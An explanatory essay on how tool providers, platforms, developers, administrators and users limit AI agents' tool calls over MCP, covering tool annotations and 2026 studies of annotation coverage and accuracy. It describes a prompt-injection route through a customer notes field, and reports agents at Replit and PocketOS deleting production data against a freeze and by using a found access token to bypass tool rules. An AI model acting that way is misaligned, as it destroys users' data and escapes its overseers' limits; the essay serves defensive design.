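# Who Writes the Security Rules for an AI Agent's Tools

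## The parties that can limit an agent's tool calls, and what each knows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description and typed arguments, such as one that reads a file, deletes a record, sends mail or moves money. Because an agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation, several parties set limits on its calls: the company that supplies the tool, the maker of the application in which the agent runs, the developer who builds the particular agent, the administrator of the organisation that uses it, and the person who types the request. Each knows different things about the situation, and their limits often conflict.

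For example, an employee asks an assistant to delete 40 test rows from the company's customer database and email a summary. The assistant has three tools: `query_customers` searches the database, `delete_records` removes rows, and `send_email` sends a message.

### The path of a tool call

Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. It connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools, and each server gives access to a resource such as a database or a mail system. The host manages its connection to each server through a separate component called a client.

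Before the employee types anything, the host asks each server for a list of its tools. It places their names, descriptions and argument types next to the request in the text that the model reads. The model then proposes a call by writing the tool name `query_customers` and a filter for test rows. The model produces only text, so this doesn't affect the database. The host checks the proposal against whatever rules it has, and if it forwards the call, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server checks the message, runs the query and returns the rows. The host adds those rows to the text that the model reads, the model proposes `delete_records` with 40 row numbers, and the process repeats until the summary is sent.

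Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not read it or see into other servers. The protocol also has no session, so a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that needs continuity returns an identifier and expects it back as an argument. The server behind `delete_records` therefore receives 40 row numbers and perhaps a credential, which don't show whether the employee asked for a deletion or whether the same agent can also send mail.

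### How a call can be wrong

A call can have the right form, come from an agent with a valid login, and still be wrong. The most obvious cause is that the model misreads the task. If it searches the name column for "test", it will also find a real customer called Testa. "Clear" might mean emptying some fields and keeping the rows. Better models make fewer such errors, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model. Its example is a request to summarise all urgent emails. What counts as urgent depends on the user and the context, so somebody has to ask the user.

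The other cause is prompt injection, text in content the agent reads that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says it arises where a system lacks a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In the employee's task, it can enter through the query result. Anyone who can fill in a customer form can write an instruction in the notes field to mail the customer list to an outside address. If the query returns that row, the host passes it to the model along with everything else, and the model has a mail tool that could carry out the instruction.

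An agent needs some of the instructions that arrive through its tools, so stripping out all of them would break it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that a tool's documentation is meant to change what the agent does. They also describe an agent that has to summarise one issue in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where an instruction came from.

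### Declaration, policy and enforcement

People use the word "limit" for three things that work quite differently.

A declaration is a statement about what a tool does. For example, the provider of `delete_records` can attach an annotation, a machine-readable label that marks the tool as destructive. The label does not block any calls by itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write in a blog post that annotations "aren't enforcement", and that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files.

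A policy is a rule that maps a proposed tool call to one of three answers: allow, ask or deny. For example, a policy might deny any call to `delete_records` on the live production database. Xiang and colleagues formalize this by writing one step of an agent's work as e = (a, I, O), where a is the action and I and O are its input and output objects. A policy is then a function π of the step and the history before it, with π(e) = 1 when the step may go ahead. One of their examples permits a money transfer only if the recipient is a verified contact. Their function has only two values, but "ask" corresponds to the risky or ambiguous cases that their design refers to a person.

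Enforcement is the step in which software outside the model carries out the policy decision. For example, the host enforces the rule on production databases by looking it up and dropping the `tools/call` message.

An instruction to the model does not reliably limit its tool calls. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing the software company Replit's coding agent when it wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent did this during a "code and action freeze" and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The freeze evidently did not lock the database. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own conduct is poor evidence of the cause. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a guarantee should not depend on a model following instructions, because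 an attacker can exploit the 1% of forbidden requests that a 99% effective guard lets through, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a rule.

### What each party knows and can enforce

The last column of the table lists the incentives that follow from each party's position. A particular company might not act on them.

| Party | What it knows that the others do not | What it can enforce | Interest that may bias it |
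|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider (writes and runs the server) | What the code behind the tool does, and whether anyone can undo it | Access checks, input checks, rate limits and delayed deletion on its own side | Wants agents to use its service with little friction, and may understate risk |
| Platform (makes the host and sets its defaults) | The whole conversation, and every tool connected to it | Whether a call leaves the host, and whether the user sees a question first | Frequent questions make its product tiresome |
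| Application developer (builds the particular agent) | What the agent is for, and what normal arguments look like | Which tools the agent has, and checks on arguments in the application's code | Wants the agent to finish its tasks |
| Administrator (sets rules for all agents in an organisation) | Which systems are live, and what the organisation's contracts and legal duties require | Credentials and network routes; rules on calls, where the host supports them | Answers for incidents more than for lost time, and may deny too much |
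| User (makes the request) | What the request meant | Refusal of a call, where the host asks | Wants the task done, and may approve without reading |

The provider has the advantage of receiving every call to its service, whatever route the call takes. In April 2026 a coding agent, the editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the hosting company that stored the data, recounts that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and called Railway's programming interface (API) directly. The API ran the deletion at once, whereas deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A host rule about a tool named `delete_records` would not have applied, because the call did not go through such a tool. Railway recovered the data.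 Only Railway could add the same protection to its API, and according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions over the API have since also stayed reversible for 48 hours.

PocketOS and Railway gave compatible accounts, but each drew attention to the other's share of the responsibility, in line with its own interests. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. He objected that one call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. Railway's notice of the change mentions the account-wide token on a developer's machine. TechSpot adds that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, which gave it a commercial reason not to restrict them. Abdelwahab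 gives a more ordinary reason for the old behaviour, which is that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests immediately. Tom's Hardware read his post as an admission of some culpability.

Administrators and users know things that no program can look up, but they have less control than the table may suggest because they depend largely on other people's software to enforce their decisions. An administrator can withhold a credential or close a network route, but a rule such as "no agent deletes in production" works only if the host, or a gateway between host and server, enforces it. A user can refuse a tool call only if the host prompts the user for approval.

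One company can also appear in two rows of the table. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all have people in the group that works on annotations for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the protocol's maintainers note that such companies build both hosts and servers at scale. Such a company labels tools as a provider and, as a platform, decides how much to trust such labels.

Older software needed fewer people to write its rules. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for, picks permissions from a list drawn up by the operating system's makers, and shows them to the user at installation. An agent has no such fixed purpose, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, and the right permissions become known only when the user states a task. If the task is to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, the agent should be able only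 to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. No provider or administrator could have written the rules for either task in advance, and most users would not think to write them.

### How published guidance divides responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility in its June 2026 brief and names five kinds of actor. Model developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models, and they still have work to do on prompt injection. Deployers, which include both application developers and administrators, can isolate the agent, restrict its access to what the task needs, monitor it and keep logs. Third parties such as merchants and websites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what permissions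 to grant, and the brief notes that the potential damage grows with those permissions and that some users can judge the risk better than others. The list defines the fifth kind, providers of tools and of the software around the model, but gives them no duty, which is a strange omission given that the brief was published weeks after the PocketOS deletion.

Microsoft's safety guidance for Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, divides responsibility more simply. The framework supplies the components, and application developers must validate inputs, secure data flows and configure the tools. Developers should treat any argument from the model as untrusted, like input to a web service, and check, for instance, that a file path lies inside an allowed directory. The framework sets no limits on input length or request rate because, Microsoft says, it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your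 scenario".

That argument works well for rate limits but less well for deletion. Microsoft advises developers to consider human approval for tools that have side effects, involve sensitive data, take irreversible actions or have broad impact, yet by default the framework runs every tool without asking the user. A bare function doesn't show whether it has any of these properties, but the framework could still require the user's approval until the developer has specified whether it does.

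The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification places firmer duties on servers than on hosts. Under its rules for tools, servers "must" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, while clients "should" seek confirmation for sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In such standards, "must" is binding and "should" allows exceptions. The MCP overview is stricter with hosts, which must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce such principles. A host can therefore exchange valid messages without ever asking the user for consent.

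### Calls that no rule covers

Fail-safe defaults, a computer security principle dating from the 1970s, covers tool calls that nobody foresaw. Under this principle, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through and can go unnoticed for a long time because work carries on as normal.

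For an agent, the principle means denying any tool that is absent from every list. Agent Framework allows such a tool by default. Railway's API was also permissive by default, since a valid token was enough to delete a volume. The 48-hour window makes a mistaken permission much less harmful, but it isn't a fail-safe default in the strict sense because the call still succeeds.

Refusal by default is a bigger problem for agents than for older programs, because the permissions agents need change with each request, and an assistant that stops at every unlisted tool is of little use. An "ask" rule is a compromise, but it protects only to the extent that a person reads the question. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which users passively click through may create an illusion of oversight.

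### Five views of one deletion

The employee's assistant has now found the 40 rows. Each carries a mark that identifies it as test data, and all of them sit in the production database. The model proposes `delete_records`, on which the parties have taken the following positions:

- The tool provider declares the tool destructive.
- The platform has set the host to ask the user by default.
- The administrator denies deletion in production.
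- The application developer allows deletion of rows marked as test.
- The user, at an earlier prompt, chose "always allow".

Each party's position is reasonable given what that party knew. The provider knows what the tool does to a row but doesn't know which rows the company can do without. The administrator wanted to protect live customer data and may not have known that test rows were mixed in with it. The developer knew about the test mark but may not have known everyone who can set it. The employee chose "always allow" before this request was made.

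The host thus has a proposed call, a declaration that doesn't specify whether to allow it, and four settings that give three different answers (ask, deny and allow). What happens to the 40 rows depends on the combining rule, which turns several parties' answers into one, and on whose software applies that rule.

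## What tool providers declare about their tools

In the deletion above, the provider only labeled `delete_records` as destructive. MCP gives providers four labels of this kind. They are easy for providers to write and for hosts to read, but they leave out much of what a provider knows about its tool.

### The four hints

A server can attach annotations to each tool in the list it sends to the host. Besides a display title, each annotation block has four true-or-false fields. The meanings and defaults in this table come from the November 2025 Model Context Protocol schema reference, and the examples of host behaviour come from a March 2026 blog post by the protocol's maintainers.

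| Hint | Meaning | Value if the provider omits it | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | True: the tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | True: the tool may make destructive changes. False: it only adds things | true | If true, warn the user and show what the call would delete |
| `idempotentHint` | True: repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
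| `openWorldHint` | True: the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does. False: its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

The first three hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask the user before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, since a result from outside may carry a prompt injection. Depending on where the server runs, "outside" can mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own machine. Hosts could also use the hints to let users hide every tool that isn't read-only. According to the maintainers, no MCP client offered this filter in March 2026, and the closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

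`destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool's changes may destroy something or only add. This hint and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool makes no changes. The four true-or-false fields therefore allow 16 combinations but only ten distinct meanings, eight for tools that can change something and two for read-only tools, whose domain is either open or closed.

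A host has to check `readOnlyHint` before `destructiveHint`. An omitted `destructiveHint` counts as true, so a tool that declares only `readOnlyHint: true` is also formally destructive, and a host that checked `destructiveHint` first would warn the user before every search. Providers often set `destructiveHint` on read-only tools even though it is redundant there. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found this in more than half of the tools they surveyed.

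A host should assume that a tool with no annotations modifies things, may destroy them, has a further effect each time it runs, and deals with the outside world. The defaults also apply field by field. If a provider sets only `destructiveHint: false`, the host should assume the tool adds things, deals with the outside world, and isn't safe to repeat. These rules apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to missing information. They work only if the host follows them, and the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they do.

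### Annotations for the three example tools

Whoever provides the tools for the employee's assistant could annotate them as follows. Each block is part of a tool's entry in the server's list. The entry also contains the tool's description and argument types, which the example leaves out.

```json
[
  {
    "name": "query_customers",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": true,
      "openWorldHint": false
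    }
  },
  {
    "name": "delete_records",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": true,
      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "send_email",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": false,
      "idempotentHint": false,
      "openWorldHint": true
    }
  }
]
```

Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for writing MCP servers, gives its example tool `delete-user` the same four values. The deletion counts as idempotent because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. This also holds for `delete_records` as long as the tool takes row numbers and the database never reuses them. If the tool took a filter such as "name contains test", a second call could delete rows added since the first, and the provider would have to set the idempotency hint to false.

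Under the protocol's definition, `send_email` is additive rather than destructive because sending a message removes nothing, even though nobody can take the message back.

The most doubtful value is `openWorldHint: false` for `query_customers`. The tool reads one company database and contacts nobody, so the value fits the definition. But strangers can write in the notes field, and a host that checked only the output of open-world tools for planted instructions would miss any in the notes. A provider who understood the hint's purpose might reasonably set it to true.

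### Earlier declarations in HTTP and GPT Actions

Web services had a vocabulary like this long before agents existed. Every HTTP request names a method, and the HTTP standard sorts methods by their intended effect. A safe method, such as GET, is not meant to change anything on the server. An idempotent method has the same intended effect whether the client sends the request once or several times. PUT and DELETE are idempotent but not safe, and POST is neither. A client can therefore repeat a DELETE after a broken connection but should be careful about repeating a POST. These properties are also only declared, since a badly written service can delete data in response to a GET.

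OpenAI built on this convention in GPT Actions, a feature that lets a customised version of ChatGPT call an outside service. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describe a flag named `x-openai-isConsequential` in the service's machine-readable description. If the flag is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every run and does not show an "always allow" button. If it is false, the button appears. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT treats GET operations as not consequential and all others as consequential.

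Microsoft uses the same division for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Copilot normally offers "always allow" for GET operations but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE. Under either company's default, the employee could not have chosen "always allow" for a deletion.

An MCP host can't fall back on the method in this way, because searches and deletions are both sent as `tools/call` messages. Without annotations, the host would have to guess from the tool's name and description. This helps explain why MCP treats every unlabelled tool as dangerous, whereas OpenAI could be lenient with unlabelled reads.

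OpenAI's flag also came with a fixed response, so a provider who set it to `true` knew that ChatGPT would ask the user each time. The MCP hints describe what a tool does, and each host decides how to respond. This is probably unavoidable in a standard with many hosts, but a provider who marks a tool as destructive can't know whether any user will see a warning.

### Why the annotations are only hints

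The protocol's March 2025 revision added the four hints, after a dispute over whether they would be useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

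The outcome was a compromise. The protocol treats every annotation as a hint that clients must distrust by default, but lets each client decide how much weight to give it based on what the client knows about the server. The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 still contains this rule: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The schema reference is closer to Hosmer's position, adding that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers.

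The defaults suggest an answer to Spahr-Summers's question. If a host already treats unlabelled tools as the worst case, `destructiveHint: true` doesn't change its behaviour. Only the reassuring values (read-only, additive, repeatable, closed-world) could change it, and those are the ones a malicious server would falsely declare. So for a host that applies the defaults strictly, annotations from an untrusted server are useless for deciding whether to ask the user, and Hosmer was right. A warning from an untrusted server can still help a host that is laxer than the defaults, and there are probably quite a few of those, since clients vary.

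The maintainers make an exception for `title`, which they consider useful even from an untrusted server because they think the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems too relaxed. Under the schema reference, a title takes precedence over the tool's name on screen, so a server could present a deletion tool as "Refresh list". If the host's approval prompt shows only the title, the user would think they were approving a refresh.

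The maintainers have kept the set small since then. For instance, they considered a `taskHint` but moved it to a separate field for execution settings because it didn't really describe a tool's behaviour. The set also excludes earlier ideas for security annotations, which resemble several proposals now under discussion.

### What the hints cannot express

Each annotation covers the whole tool, whatever arguments the model supplies. One of the specification's examples, `execute_sql`, runs any query on a Google Cloud database, so it can count rows or drop a table. An honest provider has to mark it as destructive, and the host then warns the user even before harmless searches. Providers can reduce the problem by offering separate tools for reading and deleting, as in the employee's assistant, but `delete_records` still has the same label whether it deletes test rows or live customers' records.

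Since July 2026 the protocol has offered a partial way around this. A provider can mark an argument, such as a region, for the client to copy into an HTTP request header. A gateway can then act on the value without parsing the rest of the message. If `delete_records` had an argument for the environment, the provider could mark it, and the administrator's gateway could refuse any deletion in production. The provider would only have to identify the relevant argument. The administrator, who knows which systems are live, would write the condition.

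The hints also don't cover whether anyone can undo an action. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget, so the agent gives up the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the 900 euros are lost. The two booking tools would probably have identical hints, because both add a booking, deal with an outside company, and are unsafe to repeat.

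Whether an action is destructive is a separate question from whether it can be undone. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so a deletion there is destructive but reversible during that time. Sending an email to the wrong address is irreversible, even though it destroys nothing.

There is no hint for secrecy either. A tool that lists public holidays and one that lists a company's customers can both be read-only with a closed domain. The contributor olaservo, in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026), proposed explicit values for all 18 tools in the protocol's own example server, so that developers would have a complete model to copy. The project merged the change in May 2026. One of the tools, `get-env`, returns all of the server's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. It is labeled read-only with a closed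 domain, the mildest label available. That label is correct under the definitions, but a host that skips prompts for read-only tools would put any passwords or keys stored there into the model's input without asking anyone.

Trofimov and Novikov examined a different set of gaps more systematically. They catalogued eight ways tool calls can leave the outside world in a state that doesn't match the outcome of the whole task. For each one, they worked out what a tool would have to offer to prevent it, then checked whether the MCP annotations can express that requirement.

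| What goes wrong | Example | What the tool would have to offer | Can annotations express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no acknowledgment, retries, and pays an invoice twice | Recognition of a repeated operation | Only in part, through `idempotentHint` |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment went through, and it didn't | A reliable answer on whether the effect occurred, and a way to complete several effects together | No |
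| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that may never have happened | A way to settle the outcome before compensating | No |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel the flight | Prevention or cancellation of leftover effects | No |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out, and the company then refuses approval | A preview, or a hold that expires | No |
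| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room that another branch of the task reserved and then released | A way to track which effects depend on which | No |
| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Coordination of access to the shared resource | No, only whether the tool reaches outside |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see an effect, and when | No |

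The first three rows arise from the same situation, in which the agent has requested a payment and received no reply. If it retries, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may get back money it never spent. Giving up is also risky, because the payment may have gone through. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software on the agent's side can avoid this choice unless the tool provides a way to find out what happened.

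`idempotentHint` helps only with retries, and only where repetition is harmless. Payment services often make retries safe with an idempotency key, a value that the caller attaches to both attempts so that the service can recognise the second as a repeat. A tool that accepts such a key can list it among its arguments, but there is no annotation to identify it to the host as an idempotency key.

Retries matter more under the July 2026 revision of the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client can no longer resume an interrupted response over HTTP. If the connection breaks, the client loses the reply and must send the request again under a new ID. If `send_email` had already run, the recipient gets the summary twice. The revision also moved tasks out of the core protocol and into an extension. Tasks give the host a handle for checking on a long-running call, so it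 can sometimes find out what happened. But tasks can't undo anything, and the host may lose the connection before the handle arrives.

The table covers accidents. Trofimov and Novikov leave out security violations and falsely labeled tools, and they only conjecture that their three groups of failures cover every case their model can represent. Individual tools may also do better than the annotations allow. For example, a provider can explain its refund policy in the tool's description, and the model may well act on it. But a host can't build a general rule on such text because every provider will phrase it differently.

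### Proposals for more annotations

Demand for more annotations is uneven. The maintainers say that companies want many more than exist, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to isolate the agent from anything it could damage. Changes to the protocol go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The table combines the list in the maintainers' blog post with the agenda in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets out the work of a group formed in April 2026 to study annotations.

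| Proposal | Subject | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1984 | Comprehensive annotations for governance and user experience | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1862 | Tool resolution, a check before the call | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |
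| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |

The specification's July 2026 revision adopted none of these proposals and left the four hints unchanged. The group can only make recommendations. Its two facilitators, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, also wrote SEP-1913, which would address the secrecy of data. That proposal grew out of gaps their companies found while running MCP in production. SEP-1862 could help with arguments, since a check made just before a call can take into account what the model has asked for. None of the proposals' titles mentions undoing an action.

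In their blog post, the maintainers suggest five questions for judging any new annotation:

1. What would a client do differently? Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, raised this against an early draft of what became SEP-1984, because he couldn't see how a client's behaviour would change.
2. Is the annotation useful without trust? A false `readOnlyHint` leads the host to skip a prompt that it should have shown.
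3. Could the existing `_meta` field hold it? Anyone can put their own keys there, which suits a company that runs both the server and the client and is a good way to try out an idea. Other clients will ignore keys they don't know.
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools? A tool that searches email is harmless or dangerous depending on what else the agent can do.
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

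The fifth question matters most for deciding who should enforce a limit. The maintainers ask whether the proposal's value depends on the annotation being true. If it does, the proposal requires a contract rather than a hint, because a hint should still be useful when some servers get it wrong. The guarantee then belongs in the authorization system, the network connection or the software that runs the tool.

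`readOnlyHint` mainly lets the host skip a confirmation prompt, which is safe only if the hint is true. The maintainers say a host can combine the hint with other signals, such as what it knows about the server, and enforce its actual guarantees in software that doesn't depend on the hint. For example, a provider could back up the label on `query_customers` with a database login that has no write permission, so that a mistake in the label would do little harm.

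A hint that an action can be undone would have the same weakness. If a host skipped the prompt because a provider had labelled a deletion as reversible, and the label was wrong, the data would be gone. A delay on the provider's side, like Railway's, doesn't have this weakness. The hint would still be useful alongside the delay, because a host with information about the delay could reasonably show the user fewer prompts.

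## How many tools carry annotations, and how many annotations are true

A host can use the four hints only if providers supply them, and it can safely skip a prompt only if they are true. Studies from 2026 found annotations on 17% to 74% of tools, depending mostly on which servers the studies covered. Nobody appears to have checked the hints against the tools' code. The evidence on whether hints are true comes mainly from studies of the descriptions that providers write for the model.

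### A census of remote servers

Trofimov and Novikov started from MCP's official registry, a public directory where providers list their servers. On 27 July 2026 it held 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no address on the internet, and the researchers left these out because reading their tool lists would have meant running strangers' code. They sent the other 9,234 a `tools/list` request, the message a host uses to ask a server for its tools. They didn't log in anywhere or call any tool. 4,838 servers listed 98,291 tools in total, and nearly all the others failed to connect.

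Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, and all of its tools had all four hints. Without this publisher, 52.8% of tools have at least one hint and only 30.3% have all four.

The publisher seems to have used a template. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% of other publishers' tools. About four-fifths of this publisher's tools must therefore carry it. These labels may well be correct, for instance if the tools only look things up on the web. But all 35,000 or so probably reflect one decision, so they are poor evidence of how providers in general behave.

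`destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and only 3.1% have one that marks the tool as destructive. Without the largest publisher, these two figures are 11.7% and 3.2%.

More than 3.1% of tools may be able to destroy something, because the provider of a dangerous tool can leave the hint out and rely on the default. Another 9.8% of tools have a hint that marks them as non-destructive, so about three-quarters of the values that apply are reassurances, which do harm if they are false.

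### A random draw of local servers

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) examined servers that run on the user's own machine, which the census had excluded. In August 2026 the registry listed 7,258 active servers of this kind on npm, the main package library for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 at random and launched each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 completed the opening exchange of messages, 150 failed at that point, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

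One of the 195 servers had no tools. Of the other 194, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Servers that annotate only some of their tools may still exist. An earlier, unreleased run found four among 214, and Afsar calculates that the new result is compatible with a share of up to 1.5%.

If providers make one decision about annotations for each server, the sample behaves more like 194 observations than 2,766, and a few large servers can change the result. The largest server had 300 tools, so the opposite choice by its provider would have shifted the 58.8% by almost 11 percentage points. The share of servers without any annotations, 63%, is less sensitive to a single provider's choice.

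The census figure to compare with Afsar's 58.8% is 47.2%, the share of tools without any hint once the largest publisher is removed. Some of the gap could be chance, because Afsar's figure comes from so few servers. The two studies also cover different kinds of server, and a company that keeps a service online probably maintains its tool list more carefully than someone who once uploaded a package. Both studies missed about half of the servers they tried, and those could differ from the ones that answered.

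Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Sixteen ran, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make the ecosystem look better than it is, because the reference servers tend to have annotations. Choosing servers by popularity alone doesn't have this effect. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found annotations on 325. Their data may be several months older than Afsar's, since they searched for known vulnerabilities in February 2026.

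| Sample | Tools | Share without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Reachable remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random local servers from npm | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

In every row except the first, which one publisher dominates, roughly half or more of the tools have no annotations the host can use. A strict host would have to prompt the user before running any of these tools, even for harmless searches.

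### Checks against the code

One could test `readOnlyHint` directly by reading the code of tools marked read-only and counting how many write something. No published study appears to have run such a test for any of the four hints.

The closest study is *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used language models to judge from the code which tools were destructive. It estimates that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88%.

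That figure concerns missing annotations. For false annotations, Yao and colleagues estimate that in 5.4% of pairings of a host and a destructive tool, the tool would run without approval even if hosts prompted by default, because it is annotated as safe. Some of those annotations may be correct under the protocol, since Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and the protocol does not.

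Two larger studies compare tools' code with the descriptions providers write, but they don't test the four hints. A description mainly influences which tool the model chooses, while a hint can influence whether the host asks the user for approval. Because the same provider writes both, errors in descriptions are a rough guide to how careful providers are, but they don't give an error rate for hints. A true-or-false hint is easier to get right than a paragraph of text, but also easier to copy from another tool without thinking.

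*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program called DCIChecker. For each tool, it collects the name, argument types and description, along with the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It then asks a language model in separate prompts whether the description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question biases the answer. If the two answers differ, it uses another prompt to decide between them.

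DCIChecker recognises seven types of mismatch. Most examples in the table use a tool described as "Search local files by name". The last column applies the protocol's definitions to each example, which the study did not do.

| Type of mismatch | Example | Hint that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage | `openWorldHint: false` |
| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search too, but the code searches only local files | None that would mislead a host into skipping a prompt |
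| Different function | The code deletes the file | `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false` |
| Ambiguous description | The description is only "Process local files" | None |
| Heavy use of resources | The code first builds an index of the whole disk | `readOnlyHint: true`, if the code saves the index |
| Undeclared change of state | The code opens the folder's permissions to everyone | `readOnlyHint: true` |
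| Data leak | The code uploads the search term to a remote server | `openWorldHint: false` |

The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total and 11.20% of the 17,030 with a description to check. It found at least one mismatch on 35.0% of servers. Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) made up 24.8%. Many of the mismatches therefore would not make a tool's hint dangerously wrong, even if the tool had one.

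To test DCIChecker, the researchers checked 400 tools by hand, half of which it had flagged and half of which it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. They therefore report that DCIChecker catches 97.5% of mismatches. That figure is too high for the full set, where the program passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If 2.5% of the passed tools in the full set also had a mismatch, the program missed nearly 380 mismatches and caught only about 83%. About 13% of tools with a description would then have a mismatch, although this estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed mismatches in the sample.

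*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more servers with a coarser method, a program called MCPDiff. It uses a language model to list the behaviours in a server's code and those described in its README and manifest files, then measures how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers. Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 had documentation that fully matched the code, and 3,544 had documentation that mostly did. The match was only partial (40% to 80%) for 1,079 servers and below 40% for 314. These last two groups make up 13.6% of the servers.

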